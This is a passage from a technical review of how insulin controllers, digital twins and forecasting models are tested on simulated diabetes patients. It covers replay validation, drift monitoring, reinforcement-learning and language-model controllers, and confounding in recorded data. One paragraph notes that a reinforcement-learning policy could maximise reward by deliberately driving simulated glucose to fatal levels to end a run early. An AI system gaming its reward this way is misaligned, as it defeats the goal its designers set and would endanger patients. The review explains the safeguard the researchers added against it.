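ReplayBG, an open-source program, relies more on fitting the model's parameters. *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* describes how it first fits a nonlinear model by Bayesian estimation, then runs the model with alternative insulin or carbohydrate inputs. In tests of five kinds of treatment change on 100 virtual patients, ReplayBG outperformed the earlier approach in almost every case. These tests use a simulator as the reference, so they can't reveal errors that the twin and the simulator share.

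The best test on real people comes from Villa-Tamayo, Colmegna and Breton, in *Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data*. They used data from a randomised crossover trial in which the same people used both a hybrid system and a fully automated one. They built a twin from each person's data on one system, ran it on the other system, and compared the simulated results with the observed ones, for 64 combinations of person and system.

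Time in range was 84.9% in simulation and 84.3% in observation for the hybrid system, and 76.6% and 77.4% for the fully automated system. Time in range passed an equivalence test, but time below 70 mg/dL failed. This comparison is much stronger evidence than a close fit, because the twins were tested under a treatment that had not produced their data. But it covers only group averages, and both systems adjust insulin continuously, which hides some errors in a twin. The failure on low glucose matters more than the success on time in range when deciding whether a larger dose is safe.

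### Using a twin to adjust treatment

In 2021 Colmegna described a web tool that automatically collected data from patients' insulin pumps, built a new model of each patient every day, and let users explore changes to their settings. The University of Virginia used the same idea in a randomised trial of Adaptive Biobehavioral Control, published in 2025.

A six-month trial involved 72 people with type 1 diabetes who were using automated insulin delivery. Software matched each participant to a digital twin and used it to re-optimise the system's settings every two weeks. Participants could also test changes, such as a different overnight basal rate, on their twin before making them. According to University of Virginia's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn't Automation* (2026), time in range rose from 72% to 77% and HbA1c fell from 6.8% to 6.6%. The five-point rise is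 about 72 more minutes in range a day, a useful gain for people who already met the usual 70% target.

The trial supports the combination of automatic adjustment and personal experimentation, but it is weaker evidence that the twins were accurate. A twin with a mediocre estimate of insulin sensitivity might still move settings in the right direction, and frequent updates let the software correct a bad change. *From narratives to numbers and back* credits the improvement to the adjustments that participants made after replaying scenarios, but the trial can't show how much of the 5-point rise came from their decisions and how much from the software's.

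### Checking a twin while it is in use

A twin that was accurate in March may be wrong in June, after an illness or a change in weight. *Betting against the simulator* (Bortolato, 2026) describes a way to detect this as data arrive. After each real outcome, such as one day's glucose, the method runs the twin many times from the same starting state and under the same treatment. If the twin is accurate, the real day should look like one of the simulated days.

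A scoring function T gives higher values to outcomes that seem more typical of reality than of the simulator. The monitor sets T before it sees the new day and improves it afterwards, by learning to tell real days from simulated ones. With a real outcome X and M simulated outcomes Y₁ to Y_M, the payoff from the day's bet is

E = (M + 1) × T(X)/[T(X) + T(Y₁) + … + T(Y_M)]

Suppose four simulated days score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the real day scores 3. The payoff is 5 × 3/6 = 2.5, so a gambler who staked everything would have 2.5 times as much money. If the real day had scored 0.5, the payoff would have been 5 × 0.5/3.5, or about 0.7. When the twin is right, the five days are interchangeable, so each day's share of the total score averages one fifth and the average payoff is exactly 1, whatever the choice of T.

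The monitor multiplies the payoffs from day to day, though in practice it stakes only part of the money in some bets. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake is at most 1 in 20, so an alarm at that level keeps false alarms to 5% or less, even if researchers check the total every day and stop whenever they like. Four days with a payoff of 2.5 would bring the total to 39 times the starting stake and set off the alarm.

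Bortolato tested the monitor in a simulated trial of five insulin-dosing strategies, using simglucose to simulate both the participants and their twins. The trial had three stages, each adding 50 participants drawn from ten virtual adults. After each of the first two stages, it dropped strategies that were doing badly and moved their participants to the best remaining one. The monitor ran each twin 16 times from the participant's current state under the participant's assigned strategy.

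When the twins were exactly right, the monitor raised a false alarm in 2% of trials. A version that ignored the participant's history and started every twin from rest raised one in 95% of trials, because people carry insulin and glucose over from the day before. A version that also ignored which strategy the participant was on raised a false alarm in every trial. Rerunning an ordinary t-test after each day gave false alarms in 46% of trials.

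The monitor also detected real faults. When Bortolato lowered the participants' insulin sensitivity by 25%, the monitor raised an alarm after a median of four participant-days. In a subtler test, participants on the two most intensive strategies ate an unannounced 20 g snack at bedtime. The monitor detected the change in 99% of trials, after a median of 32 participant-days. The snack had protected participants on one of these strategies from night-time lows, so that strategy remained until the end of 93% of trials instead of 27%. Without the monitor, researchers could have credited the dosing strategy with a benefit that came from the snack.

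For a single patient, Bortolato suggests separate monitors for nights without food, the hours after declared meals, and the rest of the day. An alarm only during the rest of the day would point to undeclared meals, while an alarm at night would point to a fault in the twin's basic physiology. A monitor that raises no alarm doesn't prove that the part of the twin it checks is right.

The method is harder to use on real people because its guarantee requires the twin to start from the person's true internal state, including insulin under the skin and food in the gut. In the simulated trial, the simulator supplied these values exactly. In a real trial, researchers would have to estimate them from sensor and pump records, and small errors in the estimates could build up over a long period and cause a false alarm.

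The monitor also tests the twin only under treatments that people actually receive. In the snacking test, separate monitors for each strategy flagged one affected strategy in 99% of trials but the other in only 64%, because the trial usually dropped the second strategy after about ten participant-days. If a replay recommends a dose far outside a person's usual range, the monitor can't check the twin's prediction for that dose until the person has taken it.

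## How are insulin controllers and AI systems tested on virtual patients?

Researchers comparing two controllers on virtual patients must choose the conditions both will face, including meals and sensor errors. These choices can change time in range by ten percentage points, while the newest AI systems beat established methods by only two to four points on their main scores.

### Setting up a fair test

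Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned controller on ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents from S2013, in a set-up that includes most of what a good test needs. Each patient ate four meals a day, averaging 70 g of carbohydrate at 7 a.m., 30 g at 10 a.m., 110 g at 2 p.m. and 90 g at 9 p.m. Meal times varied randomly with a standard deviation of an hour, and meal sizes by 10%. The simulated person's carbohydrate estimates ranged from 30% too low to 10% too high. Insulin sensitivity varied by 30% in adults and 20% in adolescents. The test lasted 90 simulated days, and the researchers saved the random variations so that every controller was tested on the same days.

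A controller's results depend on which virtual patients a study includes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2022) used all 30 simglucose patients. Its PID controller, tuned separately for each patient, kept adults' blood glucose in range 65.8% of the time but children's only 54.2%. A study without children, such as Zhu's, therefore tests on easier patients.

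Regular meals help a controller that learns, because it can pick up the timetable and dose before each meal. Fox, Lee and colleagues pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) that two earlier studies used the same fixed meals for training and testing. They gave their own controller random meals, and its average risk score fell by a further 24% as the meals became more predictable. When Emerson and colleagues removed the random timing and the snacks, their main controller's time in range rose by 6.4 percentage points, or about 90 minutes a day.

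Errors in counting carbohydrate can favour one controller over another. The virtual patients in Zhu's test undercount by 10% on average, so their boluses don't cover about 30 g of the day's 300 g and glucose tends to run high. The baseline was a bolus calculator with low-glucose suspend, which stops basal insulin when glucose is low but can't add any. The learned controller could double the basal rate, so part of its advantage may come from correcting an insulin shortfall that the baseline couldn't. Emerson and colleagues instead tested patients who overcounted by 20% or 40% on average.

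Real sensors are noisy and also lose their signal sometimes. When Emerson's team deleted up to 30 minutes of readings once or twice a day, their learned controller's time in range fell by 7.3 percentage points. They had filled the gaps with the target glucose value to keep the PID controller from giving a large dose without data. The learned controller could not distinguish these values from real readings, a problem that a test with an unbroken signal would have missed.

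Testing on simglucose patients is also easier because their physiology doesn't change. Each of Emerson's policies was trained on 208 days of data from the same patient it was tested on.

Controllers may also receive different information. Fox's controller receives only the last four hours of glucose and insulin data. The one that Kwon and colleagues tested in 2026 also receives the size of the next scheduled meal and the time until it, up to three hours ahead. It can therefore give insulin early for that meal, whereas a pump would normally detect the meal only from rising glucose unless the user announced it.

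The same problem affects comparisons with a baseline. Emerson and colleagues' PID baseline is strong because they searched for the best settings for each patient. But PID uses only glucose, while the learned controller also had an estimate of the carbohydrate still being absorbed. They acknowledge that this may explain part of the learned controller's gain.

In all three early studies, the researchers adapted a policy to each virtual patient and then tested it on that same patient. This shows whether a method can personalise dosing after weeks or months of data, but not how the controller would behave on its first day with a new patient. To test that, researchers need held-out patients, whose data were not used in training.

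Training is random, so the same method can produce a good policy on one run and a dangerous one on the next. Fox and colleagues warned that the usual practice of testing the final policy on a handful of runs gave unrealistic estimates. They trained several times, used separate validation runs to choose the best policy, and then tested it for thousands of simulated days. But a pump that keeps learning on a real person can't discard a bad policy after seeing it fail in a simulator. According to Emerson and colleagues, when Fox's team tested the final policy instead of the best one, almost half of the test runs ended with glucose outside the physically possible range. Emerson's team retrained a close variant of Fox's method and tested the final version, which kept glucose in range 34.9% of the time. In 13.3% of runs, glucose went below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL.

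Simulating more days can't make up for having few virtual patients. Sarkar ran 100 random days for each of 20 virtual patients and wrote that this gave far more statistical power than a small human trial. The many days give a precise average for those 20, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about a 21st patient, which depends on how much patients differ.

A good report gives several measures, because a single measure can look good for the wrong reason. Emerson's retrained version of Fox's controller had the steadiest glucose of the five controllers, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 29.6%, below the recommended limit of 36%. But this was largely because its patients' glucose was above range 61% of the time.

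### From tuned controllers to learned ones

Engineers first used virtual patients to tune model predictive controllers. Such a controller needs a setting for how hard it pushes glucose towards the target, and a simulator lets engineers try many settings without risk. Magni and others published a simulated trial of this kind in 2007. If engineers report results on the same virtual patients they used for tuning, those results will overstate how well the controller works.

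Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Zhu and colleagues tried four reward functions on the average virtual adult, got time in range of 75%, 88%, 86% and 93%, and kept the one that gave 93%. Choosing the best of four is reasonable, but it makes 93% a biased estimate of how well the method works. However, they reported their main results on separate, longer runs with individual patients.

Fox's and Emerson's teams both took their reward from Magni's work. It is the negative of this risk score:

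risk(G) = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln G)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

Magni's risk score is zero at a glucose level of about 139 mg/dL. It is 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL but only 3.5 at 180. Kovatchev's risk index is lowest near 112 mg/dL and about the same at 70 and 180. A policy trained on Magni's score will therefore aim for higher glucose than one trained on Kovatchev's index, and accept more mild highs to avoid lows.

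Every reward of this kind is zero or negative, so a policy could get the best total by ending the run quickly, which in the simulator means driving glucose to a fatal level. To prevent this, Fox and colleagues added a penalty of 100,000 for glucose below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. They also designed the controller's output so that half of its range meant no insulin, so the policy could easily learn to give none.

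With unannounced meals, Fox's controller cut the median risk score from 8.34 to 4.24 compared with the baseline algorithms, and total time with low glucose fell from 4,610 simulated days to 6. This showed that a learned policy could manage meals in the simulator without anyone counting carbohydrate. Emerson and colleagues reported that personalising a policy took about 7,000 simulated days of training. That is about 19 years, so a policy could not be trained this way by trial and error on a real person.

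Zhu and colleagues cut that requirement by training a general policy for 1,500 days on the average virtual patient, then adapting it to each person for 30 more days. Their controller chose among five basal rates, from zero to double the usual rate, while the standard calculator set the meal boluses. Time in range rose from 77.6% with the baseline to 80.9% in adults, and from 55.5% to 65.9% in adolescents. A version that could also give glucagon reached 85.6% in adults and 78.8% in adolescents. The researchers wrote that the simulator's main limitation was overestimating how well treatments work.

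Emerson's team removed the trial and error by using offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from existing records of another controller's doses. The records came from the PID controller, with random variation added to its doses. But a learning program may overestimate the value of doses that are not in its records. TD3-BC, the team's best all-round method, addresses this by adding a training term that keeps the policy's doses close to the recorded ones.

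TD3-BC kept glucose in range 65.3% of the time, against 61.6% for the PID controller, and below 70 mg/dL 0.2% of the time, against 0.4%. It beat PID with as little as 100 days of data, which a clinic could realistically collect. But the result depended heavily on the controller that supplied the data. When the team collected data using the twentieth-best PID settings instead of the best, TD3-BC still beat the controller it learned from, but its time in range fell by 13.2 percentage points.

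Sarkar describes G2P2C, a 2024 method in which the policy also learns to predict the next glucose value and tries out short plans before choosing a dose. Researchers have also begun to test learned controllers on patients outside the training group, and to use language models as controllers.

### Training on one patient and testing on nine

Safe reinforcement learning adds an explicit limit on harm to the usual goal of earning reward:

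maximise E[Σ γᵗRₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗCₜ] ≤ d

Rₜ is the reward at step t, Cₜ is a cost for dangerous glucose or for intervening too often, and d is the cost limit. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight, and E is the average over many runs. One common approach multiplies the cost by a weight that grows whenever the policy exceeds the limit, then subtracts the result from the reward. The average covers only runs in the training environment, so a policy can meet the limit there and exceed it in a patient who responds more strongly to insulin.

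Kwon and colleagues measured how well insulin-dosing policies trained on one virtual patient work on others. They adapted the 30 simglucose patients, doubling the speed of carbohydrate absorption and reducing the effect of insulin by 20% to make glucose harder to control, and added versions with type 2 diabetes. For each age group and type of diabetes, they trained policies with eight safe-learning methods on one patient and tested them on the other nine. Training runs lasted one simulated day, and test runs lasted seven. The policies recommended boluses and meals while the basal rate stayed fixed.

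The table lists each method by its published abbreviation and gives its time in range. The last column shows what a safety filter added for unseen patients with type 1 diabetes.

| Method | Training patient | Unseen patients | Gain from filter, type 1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 |
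| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 |

Seven methods lost between 8 and 13 points. On the training patient, all seven met the researchers' example safety requirements, a time in range above 80% and an average risk index below 5. On the unseen patients, all seven met neither. PCPO lost nothing, but it had never learned to control glucose.

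The drop may have occurred because the policies overfitted to one patient or because the other nine are harder to control. Training a separate policy on each of the nine would distinguish the two, because a policy would score badly on a hard-to-control patient even if it had been trained on that patient. Either way, the drop matters to someone starting on a new device.

The filter needs no retraining. At each decision it works as follows:

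1. It takes the boluses that the policy considers most likely and pairs each with every available meal size.
2. A neural network that adapts to the patient's recent data forecasts glucose for each pair, up to two hours ahead.
3. The filter lowers the probability of any pair whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper limit, which is set somewhat under 180.

If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the filter skips the forecast, blocks insulin and orders carbohydrate. The limit of 80 rather than 70 leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL for forecasting errors. The researchers prove that if, for example, the forecast is more than 10 mg/dL too high in at most 5% of cases, a dose that passes the check keeps glucose at 70 or above at least 95% of the time. But the filter only makes risky doses less likely, so the policy can still choose one that failed the check.

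The filter added an average of 4.5 points across all eight methods for type 1 diabetes. The gains of 13 to 14 points in the paper's abstract come from two methods on patients with type 2 diabetes who use pumps. For type 2 patients without pumps, all eight methods increased time in range somewhat, but glucose became more variable with three of them. A simpler filter with fixed rules often did worse than no filter. It gave large corrections for high glucose, which caused lows, and then recommended meals that sent glucose up again.

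These gains probably overstate what the filter would do for real people. The network's forecasts were off by an average of only 2.8 mg/dL over two hours, far less than the error of even the newest real sensors. It could be so accurate because it had learned from glucose curves that the same simulator produced. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

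### Language models as controllers

DiabAgent, a diabetes benchmark for language models that Li and colleagues published in November 2026, simulates how each insulin dose affects a patient's later glucose readings. Other benchmarks, such as DM-Bench and HealthLoopQA, test models with questions about recorded histories, so the answers don't affect later readings. DiabAgent's simulator uses the Deichmann equations and eight types of patient whose insulin sensitivity varies from day to day. A patient's prescribed settings can also be wrong for them, as they often are in real life.

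The team wrote 32 scenarios in seven groups, covering meals, insulin left over from earlier doses, exercise, changing insulin needs, pumps that deliver too little, sensor errors and illness. They adapted each scenario to four to eight patients, which gave 212 tasks, each lasting 72 hours. In the main test, the controllers received no notice of meals or other events. The language models made a decision every hour, plus up to six extra decisions a day, while the conventional controllers made one every 15 minutes.

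| Controller | Overall score | Time between 72 and 144 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5 | 54.6% |
| OpenAPS | 71.2 | 51.6% |
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 70.6 | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 68.6 | 45.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67.2 | 43.6% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 66.3 | 41.0% |
| Basal-bolus with extra rules | 63.6 | 38.4% |
| Basal-bolus | 61.2 | 33.8% |

The two basal-bolus controllers are weak baselines in this test because they give a meal bolus only when someone reports a meal, and nobody did. Their scores don't measure how well a person who counts carbohydrates would have done.

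OpenAPS is the serious baseline, and only Claude Opus 5.5 beat it, by 2.35 points. Claude also kept virtual patients in the narrow target band for about 43 more minutes a day. Li and colleagues give no error bars. Every controller faced the same 212 tasks, so the uncertainty depends on how much the difference between the two controllers varies from task to task. If the standard deviation of that difference is below about 17 points, a 95% confidence interval would exclude zero. In the three tasks the paper describes in detail, the differences were +7.3, +24.2 and −18.8, though these were picked as illustrations. Tasks built from the same scenario also tend to give similar results, so the benchmark provides less evidence than 212 independent tasks would.

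How the comparison was set up matters more than the statistics. OpenAPS scored higher when it made decisions more often, with 63.2 at hourly intervals, 68.4 at 30 minutes and 71.2 at 15 minutes. Going from 30 to 15 minutes added 2.8 points, which is more than Claude's lead, so OpenAPS might well have matched or beaten Claude at its usual five-minute interval. The team's version of OpenAPS also only approximates two parts of the algorithm.

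One smaller test, however, suggests that speed alone doesn't decide the result. In three scenarios with a different pump and a faster insulin, the researchers ran a conventional background controller alone, every five minutes. Claude without that controller beat it by 8.8, 1.1 and 7.0 points, and the two working together beat it by 13.4, 3.6 and 6.8 points. But each scenario was run only once, and the background controller adjusted only the basal rate.

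Unlike the OpenAPS dosing program, Claude could also ask for a fingerstick, tell the patient to eat sugar and replace the tube that delivers the insulin. In one task, a nine-year-old girl misses breakfast after taking insulin for it and then exercises. Her sensor showed about 94 mg/dL, but Claude asked for a fingerstick, which gave 50, and then gave her 12 g of carbohydrate. It scored 72.8 on that task against 48.5 for OpenAPS. This advantage comes as much from checking the sensor as from better dosing, and it requires more from the patient. The instructions to the language models also described the benchmark's scoring objective. Claude's lead therefore shows that a language model making hourly decisions can compete with a slowed-down OpenAPS in this simulator, but not that Claude doses better than OpenAPS as people actually use it.

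Of the three, Claude did worst with an adolescent girl whose infusion site leaked, so only 15% of each dose reached her. Claude replaced the infusion set after 13 hours, and delivery returned to normal. The leak came back on each of the next two days, but Claude never replaced the set again. In its written reasons, it repeatedly attributed the weak response to unreported food or changing insulin needs, and it requested 60 boluses in three days. The girl spent 10.7% of the time in the target band with Claude and 44.6% with OpenAPS. Neither controller caused a low.

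The team then varied how much information the language model received and how often it made decisions, using Claude in every run. In another leak scenario, with hourly decisions, the model scored 55.2 with only the device's data. Adding the time and size of meals raised the score to 60.1, and adding written reports about plans and events raised it to 98.4. In an exercise scenario, the same steps gave scores of 82.1, 96.3 and 97.9. With device data only, deciding every 15 minutes instead of every two hours added 10.5 points in the leak scenario and 3.7 in the exercise scenario. The model had to process about four times as much text when deciding every 15 minutes as when deciding hourly.

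The main test left out written context, which should give a language model its clearest advantage over OpenAPS because OpenAPS can't read it. But people often don't know their infusion site is leaking, so the benefit in real life would depend on how much they could report. Each score also comes from a single run, and chance probably explains why the leak score with meal information was lower at 15 minutes (66.7) than at 30 (69.6).

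Claude also improved when it kept notes. In a seven-day test on six virtual patients, its score for the whole week was 71.1 when the researchers erased its notes every night and 74.4 when they kept them. The score reached 78.7 when Claude also reviewed each day and wrote a plan for the next. With the review, the daily score rose from 72.7 on the first day to 85.6 on the seventh, compared with a rise from 72.6 to 73.9 without any notes. The model itself did not change, but the test was small, with only one run for each of the six patients.

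In another 2026 simulator study, Sarkar tested two language models that set insulin doses. The better one outperformed its teacher, a controller based on G2P2C, by 4.4 percentage points of time in range in adults. Sarkar suggests that putting doses into words smooths out the teacher's extreme doses. A simpler explanation is the layer of fixed safety rules around the language model. Sarkar reports no run of the teacher with the same rules, so the results don't show which explanation is right. It is also unclear which figures come from new simulations, because the caption of the results table describes the data as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics" and cites the 2024 G2P2C paper.

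## What can a simulator show that recorded patient data cannot?

A simulator can show what a different insulin dose would have done to the same person at the same moment. Recorded data contain only the dose that a person or device gave, usually in response to the patient's glucose. A program trained on such records can therefore wrongly predict that insulin raises glucose. The usual accuracy tests often miss this error because they use the same kind of records.

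### Why more insulin goes with higher glucose

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 40 mg/dL. On Monday evening, glucose would reach 150 mg/dL without extra insulin, so the controller gives 1 unit and glucose ends at 110. On Tuesday, a big dinner would raise glucose to 300 without extra insulin, so the controller gives 4 units and glucose ends at 140. A line fitted to the recorded doses and final glucose levels would suggest that each unit raises glucose by 10 mg/dL.

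This is confounding, because the dinner raised both the dose and the glucose. *Interventional Flow Matching* (Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri, 2026) describes the problem using Judea Pearl's notation. The expression p(G | X, U = u) gives the probabilities of future glucose G for a patient with history X on occasions when the insulin U happened to be u. The expression p(G | X, do(U = u)) gives the probabilities when someone sets the insulin to u, whatever the glucose is doing. Dosing software needs the second set of probabilities, but ordinary records supply the first.

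Knowing the patient's history helps a program account for earlier conditions, such as glucose that was already high on Tuesday. But the insulin delivered later that evening also depends on events that the history doesn't yet include, such as a dessert at nine. Researchers could avoid this problem by varying the doses at random, and small random changes might be acceptable, but nobody would stop a person's basal insulin for four hours, or quadruple it, to get better training data.

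Recorded data are enough for some purposes, such as testing a low-glucose alarm, which has to predict where glucose is heading on its present course. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) tested alarms on recordings from four clinical trials. The alarms, set to give about two false warnings a day, caught at least 15 minutes ahead 49.5% of the lows that began within 30 minutes of a bolus and 67.6% of the others. To test whether the same kinds of forecasting program could support dosing decisions, the researchers used the UVA/Padova simulator.

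### Rerunning the same four hours

Namazi and Shakeri simulated 100 virtual adults for 15 days each under a version of Control-IQ, a commercial controller that adjusts basal insulin, suspends delivery when it predicts low glucose, and gives automatic correction boluses. They trained forecasting programs on 70 of the adults, used 10 to choose settings and kept 20 for testing. They picked four moments from each test patient's last simulated day, which gave 80 four-hour episodes.

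Every episode was replayed with the same patient, random seed, history and future meals, and only the insulin changed. One set of runs multiplied the basal rate by 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 or 4, and another added a bolus of up to three times the patient's average. The altered insulin plan was fixed in advance because Control-IQ, if free to react, would have cut insulin as glucose fell and hidden part of the effect.

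The true effect of a change is the difference between the two simulated glucose curves:

Δtrue = G(changed insulin) − G(original insulin)

In a simulator, the effect of a dose change is the difference in glucose between two runs, one with the change and one without. A forecasting program's predicted effect is the difference between its forecasts for those two runs. If doubling the basal rate lowers the simulator's glucose from 160 to 110 mg/dL but raises the program's forecast from 165 to 190, the program has the direction of the effect wrong.

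In the ordinary Control-IQ episodes, the correlation between insulin and later glucose was +0.45 for basal insulin and +0.46 for boluses. When the researchers changed the doses deliberately, the correlations were −0.93 and −0.90. The same equations produced both sets of correlations, and only the reason for the dose differed.

The researchers tested seven trained forecasting programs. ARIMAX is a linear statistical model and the others are neural networks. DLinear forecasts each signal separately, so its glucose forecast cannot respond to insulin. The table shows how often the other six predicted the right direction. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

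| Forecaster | Basal change, after 4 hours | Added bolus, after 30 minutes | Added bolus, after 2 hours | Added bolus, after 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | 4.7% | 14.5% | 13.3% | 85.7% |
| GRU | 9.5% | 12.2% | 33.7% | 76.2% |
| iTransformer | 6.1% | 7.4% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| PatchMLP | 5.9% | 7.6% | 45.6% | 76.4% |
| AttenGluco | 5.5% | 26.3% | 33.1% | 61.7% |
| Glimmer* | 5.6% | 7.7% | 42.5% | 73.4% |

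For basal insulin, all six models that responded to insulin got the direction of its effect wrong more than 90% of the time. A controller that relied on one of them would tend to cut basal insulin when glucose was high. DLinear did not respond to insulin, and its forecasts were off by about 52 mg/dL after four hours, which is the size of the effect it left out. The other six were off by 87 to 141 mg/dL, so they were less accurate than DLinear even though they responded to insulin.

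Ordinary tests gave little sign of this. When the researchers trained the same types of program on data from a trial in teenagers and adults, the typical error one hour ahead was 22 to 24 mg/dL, compared with 28 mg/dL for repeating the last reading. Fewer than 1% of those forecasts counted as clinically inaccurate. Those programs were trained separately from the ones tested in the simulator, but ARIMAX's results can be compared within the simulator. Its typical error over four hours was 27 mg/dL on ordinary days and 141 mg/dL when predicting the effect of a changed basal rate.

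The best program was right on at most about a quarter of the modest basal changes, so a lack of training data resembling extreme changes, such as four times the usual rate, would not fully explain the low scores. Three of the eight changes were modest: half, one and a half times, and double the original rate. A program that got all of those right and everything else wrong would score 37.5%, and the best score was 9.5%.

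The bolus results improve with time, probably because of meals. The forecasting programs received glucose, basal and bolus data but no meal data, so a bolus was the best sign of a coming meal. In the simulator, an added bolus changed glucose by only about 1 mg/dL after 30 minutes, but most of the programs misjudged its effect by 30 mg/dL or more. Four hours after a normal meal, the bolus has usually brought glucose back down, so in the training data a bolus does come before a fall.

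Namazi and Shakeri suggest that stronger confounding may be another reason why basal results were worse. In the ordinary episodes, an extra unit of basal insulin was associated with glucose 65.5 mg/dL higher, but in the altered runs it lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. An extra bolus unit was associated with glucose 7.5 mg/dL higher, but lowered it by 3.3 mg/dL in the altered runs. The misleading association was therefore nearly six times as large as the true effect for basal insulin, but only about twice as large for boluses. The researchers add that these associations don't prove that confounding was the only cause. They also found that programs with better bolus predictions still often chose poor doses.

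### When insulin always comes with food

Adding meal data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2024) reports an experiment on ten virtual adults in which the programs were given both carbohydrate and insulin data. The training data came from a conventional routine that sets each meal bolus using the carbohydrate ratio and correction factor.

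When a person calculates each bolus from the carbohydrate in the meal, carbohydrate and insulin rise and fall together. Suppose a person takes 1 unit of insulin per 10 g of carbohydrate, each gram raises glucose by 4 mg/dL, and each unit lowers it by 35 mg/dL. A 60 g meal with 6 units then changes glucose by 240 − 210 = +30 mg/dL. A program could instead learn that carbohydrate does nothing and that each unit of insulin raises glucose by 5 mg/dL, which also gives +30. The two explanations give the same result for every meal size as long as the bolus follows the formula. The researchers added errors of up to 20% to the carbohydrate estimates and moved boluses by up to 15 minutes, but this didn't separate the two effects enough.

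Researchers compared a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of neural network for sequences, with the rule-based forecaster from Loop, an open-source insulin-dosing system. Loop calculates the effects of food and insulin separately. On data from the usual routine, the LSTM's 30-minute forecasts had a typical error of 11.6 mg/dL, compared with 18.5 mg/dL for Loop's. The researchers then used each forecaster to choose meal boluses. After every meal, the software drew 50 random doses, forecast four hours of glucose for each and gave the dose with the lowest predicted risk.

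Median time in range was 86.2% with Loop and 77.1% with the LSTM, a difference of about two hours a day. Time below 70 mg/dL was 2.6% with Loop and 4.3% with the LSTM. The LSTM's forecasts for four hours ahead were off by about 23 mg/dL when the combination of food and insulin resembled its training data and by 63 mg/dL when it didn't. Loop's error was about 50 mg/dL in both cases. When the input was insulin without food, the LSTM tended to predict that glucose would rise.

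Recorded data could not have revealed the difference in glucose control, because the usual routine would never give many of the 50 candidate doses. The study is limited because it used one method of choosing doses and took its training data only from a manual routine. The researchers thought the problem might be smaller in data from automated systems, where insulin follows food less closely. Namazi and Shakeri's results suggest that automated systems introduce a different source of confusion, because their doses closely follow glucose.

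The same mistake appears in a model trained on data from real people. *The Safety Challenges of Deep Learning in Real-World Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Emerson, McConville and Guy, 2023) describes a neural network trained on about 1.6 million five-minute samples from 18 people who used open-source automated systems. The network predicted the next reading more accurately than both a network with built-in physiological rules and the Hovorka equations. But an estimate of each input's contribution to the predictions showed that insulin raised predicted glucose on net over four hours, and that carbohydrate lowered it about 95 minutes after a meal.

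Insulin and carbohydrate had a correlation of 0.32 in these records, much weaker than it would be under a strict mealtime routine, but large doses still mostly came with food. Missing entries added to the problem, because people often eat sugar to treat low glucose without recording it, and their glucose then rises with no apparent cause in the data. When Emerson and colleagues used the Hovorka equations to fill in meals that seemed to be missing, the network learned that carbohydrate raises glucose and that insulin lowers it for the first three hours. At four hours, it still wrongly predicted that insulin raises glucose.

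The method for estimating each input's contribution assumes that the inputs are independent, but these were not, so the exact figures are doubtful. The recorded data also didn't show what a different dose would have done to any of the 18 people, so checking whether the network was right required comparing it with the Hovorka equations, which are themselves a simulator.

### When researchers tidy up the clock

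Data preparation can also distort cause and effect. Doctors and nurses adjust treatment at irregular times, but most reinforcement-learning software is designed for decisions at regular intervals, so researchers often divide the record into blocks of, say, four hours and average the data within each. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies that trained medical policies on existing records. Forty-three of the studies used data in regular blocks, and 45 tested their policies only on historical data.

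Suppose a patient's glucose averages 120 mg/dL from 8 a.m. to noon and jumps to 250 at 12:50 p.m., and a nurse raises the insulin at 1:04. If the data are divided into four-hour blocks, the usual procedure pairs each treatment with the average glucose from the previous block. The insulin increase is then paired with the normal morning average, and the high reading falls in the same block as the increase, so the increase seems to have caused the high glucose.

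Frost and colleagues studied the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They identified 39,342 cases in which staff raised the insulin after a high glucose reading, typically within 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which staff reduced or stopped it after a low one. Dividing the records into time blocks reversed the apparent order of the reading and the insulin change in more than 70% of cases. Averaging the readings within each block also hid many highs and lows.

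The hospital records could show that the data were distorted, but not whether a policy trained on them would treat patients badly. To find out, the researchers ran a simulated trial with the 30 simglucose patients, using 18 for training, 6 for choosing settings and 6 for testing. They changed the program so that the time between decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to two hours. A reasonably good but imperfect reinforcement-learning policy acted as the clinician and generated 10 million steps of data.

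The researchers then made several versions of this dataset. One kept the original decision times, another treated every 10-minute step as a separate decision, and two more averaged the data into blocks of two or four hours. They trained three algorithms on each version, 50 times each. One algorithm copied the recorded doses, and the other two were designed to improve on those doses while staying close to them. The researchers tested the resulting policies on the six unseen patients for up to 48 hours at a time.

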